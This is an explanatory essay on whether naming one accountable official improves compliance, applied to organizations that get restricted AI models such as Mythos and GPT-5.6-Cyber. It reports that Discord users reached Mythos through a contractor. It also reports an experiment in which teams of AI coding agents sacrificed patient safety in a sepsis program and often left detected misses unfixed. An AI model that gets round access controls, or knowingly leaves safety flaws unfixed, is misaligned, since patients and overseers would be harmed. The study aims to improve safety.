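# Does a named accountable official improve safety compliance at organizations that use AI?

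## What it means to name an accountable official

A named accountable official is one identified person whom a law or contract makes answerable for an organization's compliance in some area. The practice is old and common. Chief executives certify their companies' accounts, laboratories that hold dangerous pathogens appoint someone to make sure staff follow the rules, and British banks tell their regulators which executive is responsible for what. Organizations that use artificial intelligence (AI) now face the question of who is answerable for what their staff do with it. For example, a firm that tests other companies' computer security, or a laboratory that works on vaccines, can apply to an AI developer for a model that refuses fewer of its requests than the public version would. The developer approves the organization, and the organization decides which of its staff may use the model.

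In April 2026, the AI developer Anthropic announced Mythos, a model it kept from general release because of its skill at cyberattack. Fortune (2026), citing Bloomberg, reported that a handful of users in a private Discord chat gained access to Mythos that same day, in part because one of them worked for a third-party contractor. Anthropic said it was investigating and, according to The Next Web, that it had no evidence the access extended beyond one vendor's environment. It is not obvious who at the contractor, the vendor or Anthropic should have had to explain the incident.

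### Privileged AI access

Privileged AI access is permission for a vetted organization to use an AI model with fewer refusals or greater capability than the public gets. A developer vets organizations and grants this permission through an access program. Developers train their models to decline some requests and run separate filters that block others. These safeguards also stop honest professionals in cybersecurity and biology, because a request for code that exploits a software flaw can look much the same whether it comes from a defender or a thief. Anthropic therefore offers two versions of one underlying model. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that everyone can use Claude Fable, which has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards, while organizations doing security or biomedical work can apply for Claude Mythos.

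The gap between versions can be very wide. TechRadar's *OpenAI extends 'Daybreak' security project and reveals new cyber model* reports OpenAI's figures for requests that defenders typically make when they analyze code or look for vulnerabilities. The general model, GPT-5.6 Sol, complied with 1.5% of these requests, and with 2.0% for customers in the lower tier of OpenAI's access program, Daybreak. The restricted model, GPT-5.6-Cyber, completed 95%. OpenAI also varies access in biology. Under its *Life Science Research Special Access Program*, selected institutions get more detailed answers on dual-use topics (those that serve both medicine and weapons), though the company still blocks output associated with weaponization. Sometimes the public gets no version at all, at least for a while. Google said in September 2026 that it would withhold its most powerful model, Gemini 4 Argon, according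 to Digital Journal's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026).

Proposals for such programs tend to focus on who should get access. Carter, in *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools*, recommends tiers of access that match each tool's risk, with checks on users' identity and legitimacy. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) likewise reserves the most capable systems for vetted organizations and purposes. It describes accountability at that level as "contractual and institutional", which makes the organization accountable but leaves open whether any particular person is. But a developer that has vetted a company has not vetted everyone in it. At OpenAI, for example, the customer's own workspace owner switches on Daybreak for particular users and groups. The customer therefore has much of the control over who uses the model, and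 a named official would work within the customer's organization.

### To sign, to run and to answer

A title such as "accountable executive" can hide three separate duties.

An official who signs a statement certifies that it is true. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which the US Congress passed in 2002 after the frauds at Enron and WorldCom, requires the chief executive and chief financial officer of a listed company to certify its annual and quarterly reports.

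An official who runs compliance supervises it from day to day. The Federal Select Agent Program's *Responsible Official Resource Manual* covers US laboratories registered to hold select agents, which are pathogens and toxins that the government restricts because they could cause severe harm. Under the manual, a laboratory's Responsible Official has many duties, and one is to ensure yearly inspections of every area where staff store or use these agents.

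Being accountable means facing a penalty when things go wrong. For example, British regulators can personally fine a senior bank manager for a breach in the manager's area if he or she did not take reasonable steps to prevent it.

One person may hold all three duties, or only one. A chief executive can sign without having looked at any logs, relying on signed assurances from subordinates. A safety manager can run the whole system without signing the form or risking anything beyond their job. The terms in OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* separate the duties. One individual declares that the application is accurate, the customer vouches that it has a "named functional lead" to oversee access, and the customer as an organization bears the legal consequences.

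These duties need separate evidence because each would have to work in a different way. Having to sign a filing might make an executive ask questions before it is due. Day-to-day supervision depends on the supervisor's time, knowledge and authority to stop work. A penalty works through fear, so it depends on whether anyone expects it to be imposed. A finding that certification changed company accounts would therefore be weak evidence about whether a laboratory needs a full-time compliance officer.

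Who the official answers to also matters. The state can inspect, fine and prosecute, and a regulated organization cannot switch to another regulator. Government can also control the appointment. For example, each Responsible Official needs approval from the Federal Select Agent Program, which comes after an FBI security risk assessment. A person who knowingly makes a false statement to a US federal agency can be personally guilty of a crime.

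A person named in a contract is usually not a party to it. When an organization applies for privileged access, it makes attestations, which are statements that certain facts are true or certain controls exist. OpenAI makes the attestations in its cybersecurity program part of its agreement with the organization named as the customer. If they are false, the developer's usual remedies are to cut off access and bring a claim against the customer. Unless the conduct amounts to fraud, any consequences for the employee who submitted the attestations are mostly up to the employer, which is unlikely to punish someone for a false answer it wanted.

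The boundary is not always clear. In Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, the company and the US government jointly review applications for the highest tier, which covers testing of systems like power grids. Even for that tier, the applicant accepts Anthropic's terms, and Anthropic decides whether to withdraw access.

### What "better compliance" could mean

Someone who says that an official improved compliance may mean any of four things:

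- The organization has more of the required controls in place.
- Its staff commit fewer violations.
- It reports more of the violations that occur.
- Less harm results.

Measures of safety compliance can move in different directions. Controls are the easiest to count, but a control can exist on paper without stopping anyone from breaking the rules. Violations are closer to what regulators care about, but outsiders mostly learn of them through the organization's own reports, so the count depends on both how often people break rules and how often they admit it.

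In a hypothetical laboratory with no accountable official, staff break the rules 20 times a year and report one case in five. The laboratory then appoints an official who improves training and assures staff that nobody will suffer for reporting violations. Violations fall, and staff report three-quarters of them. If the laboratory had instead appointed someone who feared for his own position, staff might have learned not to report violations.

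| Situation | Actual violations | Share reported | Reports the regulator receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| No official | 20 | 20% | 4 |
| Official who welcomes reports | 12 | 75% | 9 |
| Official who discourages reports | 20 | 5% | 1 |

Under the good official, reports more than double while actual violations drop by 40%. A regulator who saw only the last column would conclude that the bad official had nearly eliminated violations. Restatements, the corrections that companies make to financial statements they have already published, are similarly ambiguous, since a rise can mean worse accounting or more willingness to admit errors. Reporting rules also affect the count. OpenAI requires biology customers to give notice within 24 hours of suspected as well as actual unauthorized access, so an organization that takes the clause seriously will report some false alarms.

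The solution is a measure that does not depend on the organization's candor, such as unannounced inspections or records that someone else keeps. Access programs have some advantage here over pathogen laboratories. Anthropic generally requires participants in its cybersecurity program to let it retain their data to monitor for misuse, so it has a partial record of what users did even if the customer reports nothing.

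Harm is the most important measure but the least useful for statistics, because severe harm is rare. If 200 laboratories each had a 1-in-1,000 chance of a serious accident every year, the whole group would have four accidents in two decades, on average. A new rule that halved the risk would reduce that average to two. But even with no improvement, chance alone would produce two or fewer accidents in roughly a quarter of such periods. Researchers therefore measure controls, violations and reports instead, and have to argue that these track harm.

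### Why the effect is hard to measure

After choosing a measure, a researcher still needs to know what would have happened without the official. Legislatures usually create these duties after a scandal, which changes behavior by itself. Frightened managers fix problems before any law requires it, while auditors and journalists look harder and find more violations. An unusually bad year also tends to be followed by a more ordinary one, whatever the government does. In a simple before-and-after comparison, all of these changes look like effects of the new duty.

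The duty also tends to be introduced alongside other reforms. Sarbanes-Oxley required the certifications, created a new overseer for auditors and lengthened prison terms for fraud. If accounts improved afterwards, any of these changes might be the reason. Such laws also commonly bind everyone in an industry from about the same date, which leaves no unaffected group for comparison.

Organizations that voluntarily name an accountable official probably differ from those that do not. They may already be more careful, or they may have just had an accident. Comparing the two groups therefore does not separate the official's effect from the effect of these other differences.

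Researchers lean on two methods to get around this. An event study looks at a short window around the moment when news arrives and asks whether something moved more than usual. In finance that something is normally a share price. The researcher estimates from past data how a company's shares move with the market, then subtracts the predicted return from the actual one:

abnormal return = actual return − (a + b × market return)

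Here b is how strongly the shares usually respond to the market, and a is their average return when the market is flat. If a is zero and b is one, a share normally moves one-for-one with the market, so if it rises 2% on a day when the market falls 1%, its abnormal return is 3 percentage points. Outside finance, researchers also use the term for a plot of an outcome, such as violations per month, before and after a rule starts.

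The share-price version is faster, because nobody has to wait years for misconduct to surface. But it measures investors' estimate of a company's value, which combines the expected benefit of honest accounts with the expected cost of producing them. News of a law also reaches investors gradually, over months of debate. And a law that covers every listed company moves the whole market, so the market can't serve as a stable benchmark for measuring the law's effect.

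Difference-in-differences compares changes in a group that a rule covers with changes in a group it does not cover. The researcher subtracts the second group's change from the first's. Suppose a new duty applies to banks but not to insurers, and violations then fall from 10 a year to 6 at banks and from 9 to 8 at insurers. The drop is 4 at banks and 1 at insurers, so the estimated effect is 3 fewer violations a year. This assumes that violations at banks would have fallen by 1 without the duty.

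The weak point is the assumption that the two groups would have changed by the same amount without the rule, which nobody can observe. Researchers can check whether the groups moved together in earlier years, and a study that skips this check deserves suspicion. They also have to find a comparison group. Depending on the law, this might be small firms that are exempt, an industry covered a few years later, or foreign companies. Each choice raises its own doubts. Exempt firms, for example, are exempt for a reason, so they may differ from covered firms. If the rule arrived with heavier fines and more inspections, the method estimates the combined effect of all three. To isolate the effect of naming an official, researchers need organizations that got the fines and inspections but not the named official, and these are hard to find.

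Because evidence is hard to come by, people disagree about whether naming an official improves compliance. Some think it does, because a person who expects to be blamed will look harder and object sooner. Others think it changes little, because the organization adds a name to a form and keeps the same budgets, incentives and habits. A third group thinks naming works only with other measures, such as inspections that can catch a false statement, penalties that someone actually imposes, and enough authority for the official to halt the work.

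## The case for naming one person

In *Changing banking for good* (2013), the Parliamentary Commission on Banking Standards, a British inquiry into banking scandals, concluded that top bankers had dodged blame by claiming ignorance or "hiding behind collective decision-making." Regulators could rarely act against individuals because of what the commission called an "accountability firewall" of collective responsibility. The commission therefore wanted banks to assign each key responsibility to one senior person, who would keep it even after delegating the work or taking the decision to a committee. The Bank of England (2013) agreed, and quoted the commission's principle that "responsibility that is too thinly diffused can be too readily disowned."

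Naming one accountable person makes it easier to assign blame after a failure. Supporters also expect it to lead to fewer failures, for reasons that apply to laboratories and software companies as much as to banks.

### When everyone is responsible

People feel less obliged to act when others could act too, which psychologists call diffusion of responsibility. In *Bystander Intervention in Emergencies*, Darley and Latané (1968) put students in separate rooms to talk over an intercom. A recorded voice, presented as another student, then seemed to have an epileptic seizure. The intercom carried only that voice, so the students could not tell whether anyone else had gone for help. Among students who thought they alone were listening, 85% reported the seizure before the voice cut out. The share fell to 62% among those who thought one other person was listening and to 31% among those who thought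 four others were.

Darley and Latané suggest that each listener felt a smaller share of the duty and expected a smaller share of the blame. Each could also assume that somebody else had already acted. The students who stayed in their rooms were still concerned. Many had trembling hands, and they often asked the experimenter whether the victim was all right. An organization full of conscientious people could leave a safety check undone for the same reasons.

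However, a group also has more people who might act. If each of n people acts independently with probability P, the chance that at least one of them does is 1 − (1 − P)ⁿ. For five listeners who each have a 31% chance of responding, the chance is 84%, almost the same as for one person alone. But the group is slower to respond. By Darley and Latané's calculation, a lone listener had about an even chance of responding within 45 seconds, while there was no chance that anyone in a group of five would have responded by then.

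Colleagues can ask each other whether anyone has looked at the access logs, and what they know about each other seems to matter. The British Psychological Society describes experiments in which Kyle Thomas and colleagues found that bystanders respond both to whether others are present and to what they think those others know. Appointing an official without telling most of the staff would therefore solve only part of the problem.

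Moriarty (1975), in *Crime, Commitment, and the Responsive Bystander*, came closer to testing the effect of making one person responsible. He staged thefts at a New York beach and in cafeterias. Bystanders who had agreed to watch the victim's belongings were more likely to stop the thief, and at the beach they were also more likely to notice the theft. But they had promised someone face to face to do a small task for a few minutes. An executive whose name is put on a form without her agreement has made no such promise. The British commission wanted senior bankers to accept their responsibilities formally, which at least resembles what Moriarty's bystanders did.

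### An experiment with AI teams

The most direct test of naming a safety lead used AI agents, which are models that work through a task by themselves using software tools. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) gave the same programming jobs to single agents and to teams of nine, in which a manager divided the work among eight coders. One job was to build a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and cost no more than $1,000 per patient on average. No program could do both on the test data, so the agents had to choose how much safety to give up. The researchers ran each setup about 30 times on each of five Claude models.

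Overall, the single agents' programs caught 24 percentage points more of the sepsis cases than the teams' programs. The gap ranged from about 1 point on one model to 59 on Mythos Preview. Agents in teams tended to stick to their own modules. They ran the finished program on real data less often, and when they noticed it was missing patients, they were less likely to fix it.

The researchers then told every coder that it was personally responsible for the safety of the whole system. Neither this nor a rule that coders must take safety concerns to the manager reliably helped. It worked better to appoint a safety lead, one coder with the job of making the whole program meet the safety goal and permission to change any file. The researchers also tried having the manager write a safety specification for the team. They repeated the tests on a second job, a news recommender, where safety meant leaving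 out misinformation. The table gives the average gain in safety score over an ordinary team, in percentage points.

| Setup | Sepsis program | News recommender |
|---|---|---|
| Team with a safety lead | 26.4 | 1.5 |
| Team with a safety specification | 15.2 | 5.3 |
| Team with both | 31.8 | 8.5 |
| Single agent | 24.1 | 12.4 |

The results for the safety lead are promising but uneven. The lead eliminated the average gap on sepsis, though it made no difference there with one of the five models. Its gain on the recommender was too small to distinguish from chance.

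The subjects were AI agents, so these figures cannot predict how much a human compliance officer would achieve. Agents have no careers to protect, and their training teaches them to stay within their instructions. The safety lead also faced no penalty, so fear of punishment cannot explain its success on the sepsis task. It had a clear assignment and the power to act on it. The manager who received safety concerns also had a clear responsibility, but it depended on coders to raise problems and could not edit their code. A company that names an official without the power to change anything would be copying only half of what the safety lead had.

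### Questions before the signature

The main benefit of requiring a signature may come from the checks an executive makes before signing. The Foreign Corrupt Practices Act of 1977 already required American companies to keep accurate books. Lacey, George and Stoltenberg (2005) explain in *Assessing the Deterrent Effect of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act's Certification Provisions* that the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 put the burden on chief executives personally. An executive who must sign has a reason to ask where the figures came from, and perhaps to demand signed assurances from subordinates.

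The same could happen at a company with privileged AI access. Suppose a research director must certify every three months that only approved staff can use a restricted model. Before signing, she asks for the list of accounts and finds that two belong to people who have left the company. Her deputy closes them that afternoon.

*Accounting for the effects of accountability* (Lerner and Tetlock, 1999) reviews a large literature in which expecting to explain oneself can reduce bias, leave it unchanged or make it worse. Tetlock later told Government Executive (2017) that most forms of accountability do not improve judgment. Accountability improves judgment only when people know before they decide that they will answer to an audience they respect and whose views they do not know, and when they feel no pressure to justify what they have already said or done. Without these conditions, it can backfire.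 *Structuring Accountability Systems in Organizations* (Tetlock and Mellers, 2011) cites evidence that accountability sometimes makes people defensive and more committed to failing projects.

What people have to answer for also matters. Process accountability asks them to explain how they reached a decision, while outcome accountability makes them answer for how it turned out. *Process Versus Outcome Accountability* (Patil, Vieider and Tetlock, 2014) reviews experiments in which people under process accountability searched for information more thoroughly and were less inclined to keep investing in a failing course of action. One proposed explanation is that the stress of answering only for results may make people rigid, while those who know that a sound method will protect them can change their minds more safely.

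*The effects of process and outcome accountability on judgment process and performance* (de Langhe, van Osselaer and Wierenga, 2011) challenges the view that process accountability is always better than outcome accountability. According to Patil and colleagues' summary, outcome accountability hurt performance on simple analytical tasks but helped on tasks that called for more holistic judgment. RAND's *Your New Teammate Is a Machine. Are You Ready?* (2025) also reports that people relied less blindly on automated systems when they had to answer for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions. But checking who can use a model and what they did with it is mostly analytical work, which favors holding officials accountable for their methods.

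It would be better for a law or contract to require the official to state how she chose which accounts and sessions to inspect, and what she did about anything suspicious, than to have her certify that nobody misused the model. That certification makes her answer for a result she only partly controls, so she will be tempted to argue that any later evidence of misuse doesn't count. She should know before she designs the checks that a well-informed reviewer will ask her about them.

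A detailed checklist could undo much of the benefit. Patil and colleagues point out that participants in most of the process experiments did not know which procedures their evaluators preferred, so they had to find an approach they could defend to anyone. An official with a list of approved steps can follow it and stop thinking. Similarly, *Do the Right Thing*, which used a simulated business meeting, found that accountability sometimes led professional staff at advertising agencies to emphasize information that was acceptable to the people they answered to, even when it was not the most accurate. The contract can specify which subjects the official must cover, but the reviewer should be free to ask unexpected questions about them.

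### The price of a false signature

Better questions do not help if the person signing already knows that the statement is false. For that case, supporters rely on deterrence. Let G be what the signer personally gains from a false statement, L what a penalty would cost him, and p the chance that he suffers it. Signing falsely pays if

G > p × L

Suppose a false certificate would earn an executive a $500,000 bonus, while a penalty would cost him $5 million in fines and lost earnings. He would break even, on average, if the chance of a penalty were 10% ($500,000 ÷ $5 million).

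| Chance of a penalty | Expected loss | Gain minus expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | $250,000 | +$250,000 |
| 10% | $500,000 | $0 |
| 15% | $750,000 | −$250,000 |

If the chance of a penalty is 5%, the executive profits from lying, on average, but at 15% he does not. That chance is the probability that someone discovers the falsehood multiplied by the probability that an authority then punishes the person who signed. If each is 30%, the chance of a penalty is 9%, and the executive still profits from lying, on average.

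By the same arithmetic, a fine on the company might not deter him. Suppose he owns 0.1% of the company's shares, and a regulator fines the company $50 million. His share of the loss would be about $50,000. Even if the fine were certain, he would still gain $450,000 unless the company also dismissed him or took back the bonus. A larger fine would fall mostly on the other shareholders.

The British commission made a similar complaint about bankers' pay. Banks paid bonuses before the long-term consequences of a decision were clear, so an executive could keep the reward for a deal that later went bad. The commission proposed that banks defer much more of their senior staff's pay, in many cases for up to ten years, and cancel it if misconduct came to light. It also wanted a criminal offense of reckless misconduct for senior bankers that could carry a prison sentence, a penalty that isn't limited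 by how much money a person has.

Carelessness is probably more common than lying, and a penalty can discourage it too. Suppose a review costing $20,000 of an official's own time and money would cut the chance of a $5 million penalty from 2% to 1%. The review is worth doing because it lowers the expected loss by $50,000. But the penalty has this effect only if it covers carelessness. Sarbanes-Oxley's criminal penalties apply to knowing or willful violations, so a chief executive who merely failed to check has less to fear from them. The British standard of reasonable steps is broader, since a senior banker who never checked would struggle to show that he had taken any.

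This assumes that signers understand the risk realistically and that the risk is large enough to matter. The commission itself found that action against senior bankers had been unusual despite multiple banking failures. Politicians often propose prosecuting more executives. Buell (2024), in *The Limits of Individual Prosecutions in Deterring Corporate Fraud*, describes such calls as "endless" and doubts that the problem is that simple.

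### Someone to call

A named official also gives regulators and suppliers one person to contact. Suppose an AI developer notices at midnight that a customer's account is probing a hospital's network. The hospital may have ordered a test, or someone may have stolen the account's password. Cutting off the account could interrupt legitimate work, but writing to a general inbox and waiting for a reply could give an intruder until morning to continue. An official who knows the customer's projects could confirm within minutes whether the probing is authorized, and suspend the user if necessary.

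Regulators have a similar need when they want an organization to fix something. In its response to the commission, the Bank of England envisaged that a bank with serious failings might send its regulator a letter of commitments and name one person to carry them out. The regulator would then know whom to ask about progress, and the bank could not pass the question from one department to another.

This benefit requires an official who answers the phone and has the authority to shut off access, with a deputy for nights and holidays. It can occur without fear of punishment or any improvement in judgment. The best person for this role may not be the best person to sign the certificate. A chief executive has more to lose if the certificate is false, but probably doesn't know who was using the model at a given time.

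## The case that a named official is not enough

In 2012, JPMorgan Chase lost $6 billion on a flawed trading strategy run from London. Bank Director's *Do Risk Committees and Chief Risk Officers Make Banks Safer?* (2012) pointed out that the bank already had a chief risk officer and a board committee to oversee risk. One loss at one bank can't show that such officers are useless, since nobody knows what JPMorgan would have lost without one. Some people conclude from cases like this that naming an official changes little and may even do harm, while others conclude that it works only alongside other measures.

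### Compliance on paper

An executive who must sign a statement for the first time may well ask where the facts came from. By the tenth time, an assistant may send each department last quarter's version with a new date, and each department may confirm that nothing has changed, without lying but also without checking.

Outsiders may also learn very little from the signature. Suppose 80% of the organizations that apply for privileged AI access have good controls, and all of those organizations sign a statement that they do. How much a developer learns from a signature depends on how many of the remaining 20% also sign.

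| Share of badly controlled applicants who sign | Share of signers with good controls |
|---|---|
| 100% | 80% |
| 50% | 89% |
| 10% | 98% |

If everyone signs, the developer learns nothing from the signatures. Skeptics expect nearly everyone to sign, because signing takes little effort and refusing means losing access.

Research on environmental regulation gives this case some support. *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic* (Short and Toffel, 2010) examined American industrial facilities covered by the Clean Air Act that had committed to regulate themselves. Those with poor compliance records were significantly less likely to follow through. According to *The Benefit of Self-Regulation Policies* in strategy+business, the same researchers had earlier found that self-policing can help companies with good records but probably won't improve those with a history of violations.

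Sociologists use the term "symbolic compliance" for an organization's adoption of visible structures that signal compliance without changing what people do. Lauren Edelman's 1992 article on American employment law, which Talking About Organizations' *Organizations and Law* summarizes, traced the problem to vague laws. The Civil Rights Act banned discrimination but did not clearly define it, so employers had to work out what it meant and how to measure their own compliance. An employer could then point to its grievance procedure or anti-harassment policy as proof that it obeyed the law.

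Courts came to accept this kind of proof. In *When organizations rule* (2011), Edelman, Krieger and colleagues analyzed 1,024 federal opinions in employment discrimination cases from 1965 to 1999 and found that judges became more likely over time to infer from the mere presence of such structures that an employer had not discriminated. Judges deferred most when plaintiffs had little clout and when the case depended on something about the employer that nobody could observe directly. In *When “Best Practices” Win, Employees Lose* (2015), Krieger, Best and Edelman found that employers fared much better when judges relied on these structures without examining them.

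An AI developer could make the same mistake. If its contract asks for "appropriate oversight", a customer can name an official, write a policy and submit both. A reviewer with hundreds of applications might accept them, particularly because it is hard to observe whether staff use a model responsibly. However, the research on judges shows only what they accepted as evidence. An employer's procedures could have reduced discrimination even if a judge accepted them too easily.

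### When banks appointed risk officers

American banking offers a more direct test. Rules under the Dodd-Frank Act, passed in 2010 after the financial crisis, required publicly traded banks with at least $50 billion in assets to have a chief risk officer, and required these banks and somewhat smaller ones to have a risk committee on the board. Balasubramanyan, Daniel and colleagues (2019), in *Causal Impact of Risk Oversight Functions on Bank Risk*, used difference-in-differences to compare banks that had to create these roles with banks that already had them. Risk fell in both groups after the law, but it did not fall more at the banks that had to create the roles than at the others.

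The researchers later extended their data to 2018 and ran 120 versions of the analysis, with different methods and measures of risk. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *What Dodd-Frank Tells Us About the Impact of Risk Oversight Functions* (2023) reports that 83% of these versions showed no statistically significant effect on risk. Risk fell significantly in 3%, about what chance would produce at the usual threshold, and rose significantly in 14%. The 14% is weak evidence of harm because the versions share much of their data.

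These results are stronger evidence about committees than about officers. In the 2019 version, 14 banks had to create a committee, but only four had to name a chief risk officer, too few to rule out a moderate benefit. Banks that already had these roles were also about as risky as the others before the financial crisis, but their risk rose more during it, which may have left them more room to improve afterwards. And banks make money by taking risks, so a good risk officer might tell an overly cautious bank to take more of them, whereas a laboratory has no such reason to want more misuse of its AI model.

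Other evidence suggests that an official can make things worse. *The Hazards of Expert Control* (Pernell, Jung and Dobbin, 2017) studied banks' use of derivatives, contracts whose value depends on something else, such as a loan or a currency. According to the University of Toronto, the study examined the 157 largest American banks from 1995 to 2010 and found that those with a chief risk officer made substantially more use of the riskiest derivatives, but not of the safer, traditional types.

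Pernell and her colleagues offer two explanations. Risk managers had come to see their job as raising profits for a given amount of risk, so they favored the new derivatives. Other managers may also have become less careful about risk once someone else was in charge of it. The second explanation complicates the case for naming one person. Darley and Latané's experiment suggests that people do less when they share responsibility, but giving it all to one person might lead everyone else to stop watching. Still, a bank might have hired a chief risk officer because it already planned to expand in derivatives, and the plan would then explain both the hire and the expansion. Pernell also notes that many Canadian banks appointed chief risk officers before the crisis and got into much less trouble.

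### Who takes the blame

A named official gives everyone else someone to blame. In *Shifting the Blame* (2012), Bartling and Fischbacher ran laboratory experiments in which participants could choose a fair allocation or an unfair one, or delegate the choice to another person. Participants could also punish each other, which showed whom they held responsible. Delegating the choice shifted the blame effectively, and the prospect of avoiding blame gave people a strong reason to delegate.

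A board might halve the budget for monitoring an AI model and leave an official to certify the monitoring that remains. If someone then misuses the model, investigators are likely to start with the official who signed. She may have collected sub-certifications, which are signed assurances from subordinates, and can say that she relied on them. The blame could end up with a team leader who never saw the budget.

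The experiment doesn't match this case exactly, because the person who was given the choice could still choose fairly, while an official with no money may have no good option. Observers who knew the official had no money might blame the board instead, but the certificate probably won't mention the budget.

Fear of blame can also keep officials from reporting violations. Suppose an official certifies in March that only approved staff can use a restricted biology model. In April she finds two chemists sharing a password. If she tells the developer, she gives it evidence that her March certificate was false. If she resets the password and keeps quiet, probably nobody will find out. The threat of a personal penalty, meant to make her careful, gives her a reason to hide a minor violation that others could have learned from. The developer could help by promising not to punish officials who report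 promptly, but this would also reduce the penalty for certifying without checking.

The risk of personal loss also affects who would take the job. A 1% chance each year of losing $3 million costs $30,000 a year on average, so a sensible candidate would want at least that much extra pay. A large bank can afford this more easily than a university laboratory with eight staff. If the laboratory can't pay, the people still willing to serve may be those who underestimate the danger or are too junior to refuse. The laboratory would then have a worse person in charge than it would have chosen without the duty.

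### What a signature leaves behind

Supporters can reply that even a thoughtless signature creates a record. Years later, an investigator can find out who made a statement and when, and ask what that person had checked. The signer can't easily claim that the matter belonged to another department. So certification could help punish misconduct even if it did nothing to prevent it.

The record's usefulness depends on how specific it is. "We maintain adequate controls" is so vague that an investigator would struggle to prove it false, and Edelman's research suggests that such a statement may help the organization more than the investigator. "On March 3, I compared all 140 active accounts with our staff list" is either true or false, and the developer may have records that help show which.

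There is also evidence that making someone responsible can change results. In *Best practices or best guesses?* (2006), Kalev, Dobbin and Kelly followed 708 private American workplaces from 1971 to 2002. They compared ways of increasing the share of managers who were white women, Black women or Black men. Training and evaluations meant to reduce managers' bias did the least. The broadest gains came when employers assigned responsibility for diversity, for example by appointing dedicated staff or creating a committee.

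These gains are hard to reconcile with the view that such structures are only for show. But the researchers' category covers plans and committees as well as individual posts, so not all of the gains can be credited to a named person. Diversity staff also had a continuing job, unlike an official who only signs a form once a quarter. And many of these employers chose to set up these structures, so they may have cared more about the result to begin with.

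### What else an official might need

On the conditional view, both the failures and the successes make sense, because officials differ in what they are able to do. Its holders usually want some version of these five conditions:

- Authority over budgets and staff, including the power to stop work.
- Sight of what people actually do, through records, visits or both.
- Independence from the managers whose work the official checks.
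- Inspection by outsiders whom the organization does not control.
- A credible penalty for false statements or neglect.

To prevent a violation, an official has to notice it, be willing to object and be able to stop it. Sight helps with the first. Independence makes objecting less costly, and a penalty makes silence more costly, though only if an inspector or someone else is likely to discover the silence. Authority lets the official act on the objection. If the three steps are independent, then

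chance of stopping a violation = chance of noticing × chance of objecting × chance of succeeding

Suppose an official starts with a 10% chance at each step, and reforms can raise any of them to 90%.

| Steps raised to 90% | Chance of stopping a violation |
|---|---|
| None | 0.1% |
| One | 0.9% |
| Two | 8.1% |
| All three | 72.9% |

Improving only one step achieves almost nothing, and after improving two, the official still fails more than nine times in ten. Improving the third as well raises the official's success rate by about 65 percentage points. If the conditions multiply, an organization should start by looking for the weakest one, whereas if they added up, each reform would be worth the same amount and it could start with the cheapest. A researcher who studied the reforms one at a time might wrongly conclude that none of them mattered.

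David Andrukonis, a risk manager at the American mortgage company Freddie Mac, seems to have lacked only authority. *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk* (Ellul and Yerramilli, 2010) recounts that he tried to warn senior managers about risky mortgages before the financial crisis but could not restrain them. Conversely, a research director who can suspend any user, but never sees what users ask the model to do, would not know whom to suspend.

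In real organizations, one condition can sometimes make up for another, so a weak condition does less damage than the formula implies. An outside inspector may notice what the official misses, and a respected official might talk a manager out of a bad idea without any formal power.

Ellul and Yerramilli also provide the main statistical evidence for the conditional view. They scored the strength of risk management at the 74 largest publicly listed American bank holding companies. The score reflected whether the chief risk officer held executive rank, whether he or she was among the five best-paid executives, and how the officer's pay compared with the chief executive's. It also reflected how often the board's risk committee met and whether the committee's outside members had banking experience. Merely having a chief risk officer did not count toward the score. The risk officer was among the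 five best-paid executives only about 20% of the time.

Banks had lower risk in the year after they scored higher. An increase of one standard deviation in the score (a typical amount of variation) was associated with a fall of 0.62 standard deviations in how badly the bank's shares performed on the market's worst days. Banks with high scores in 2006 also traded fewer derivatives and had a smaller share of bad loans during the crisis, though their profits were not significantly higher. The researchers compared each bank with itself over time, so a permanently cautious culture cannot explain the result, but a new chief executive who both cut risk and promoted the risk officer could.

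This seems to conflict with Pernell's finding that banks with risk officers used more risky derivatives. In a release on Newswise, Pernell says that banks made risk experts into executives and gave them "a lot more power". The two studies measure different things, and one looks only at whether an officer existed. But the conflict also suggests that the list of conditions is incomplete. Power will not make an organization safer if the official believes that doing the job well means increasing profits. The AI safety lead in Srinivasan and colleagues' experiment had both permission to change any file and an explicit instruction to meet the safety goal.

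Evidence from outside banking supports some of the other conditions. Short and Toffel found that facilities were more likely to keep their commitments when regulators watched them and their competitors closely. Kalev and Dobbin (2006), in *Enforcement of Civil Rights Law in Private Workplaces*, note that early studies credited government reviews with improving both the number and the rank of Black employees. In the 708 workplaces, training, mentoring and networking programs worked better at employers that had also established responsibility for diversity, as one would expect if these measures strengthen each other.

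The case for penalties is less clear. The facilities Short and Toffel studied were more likely to follow through if they had made their commitments without an explicit threat of sanctions. Organizations that volunteer may be more sincere, or threats may encourage organizations to do only the minimum. Short and Toffel still conclude that self-regulation cannot replace deterrent enforcement.

### Conditions that excuse any failure

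Defenders of the conditional view can explain away almost any result. When an official fails, they can usually find a missing condition, and when an official succeeds, they can say that the conditions were good enough. Suppose organizations have a 70% chance of meeting each of the five conditions, independently. Only about 17% would meet all five (0.7⁵), so defenders could blame a missing condition for any failure at the other 83%.

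The Dodd-Frank results show how this can happen. Balasubramanyan and colleagues suggest that banks might have appointed officers without giving them any power, which would fit the conditional view. But they question whether this is likely, given how closely regulators supervise these banks. The rules required the chief risk officer to report directly to the chief executive and the board's risk committee. Someone who had listed independence as a condition before seeing the results might have judged that the banks met it.

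To make the view testable, its supporters would have to say in advance what counts as meeting each condition. They could require, for example, that the official can suspend any user without asking permission, sees usage records within a day, and faces at least one unannounced inspection a year. They would then predict fewer violations at organizations that meet every condition than at those that meet only some. Ellul and Yerramilli did something close to this when they used scores from 2006 to predict what happened in 2007 and 2008, but they chose the score's components after the crisis, when they already knew which banks had failed.

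### Questions that divide the two positions

The first disagreement is over whether certification has changed conduct anywhere. If companies kept more honest accounts once their executives had to certify them, and comparable companies without that requirement did not, it would be hard to argue that signatures are only paperwork. If nothing changed, people who think certification works only under certain conditions could still defend that view, but they would have to identify a condition that was missing.

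They also disagree about punishment. If penalties are essential, a duty that nobody enforces should have no effect, and officials should become more careful after regulators punish one of their peers. If a clear assignment is enough, some benefit should appear even where punishment is rare. Skeptics expect more punishment to produce more defensive paperwork and fewer reports of problems.

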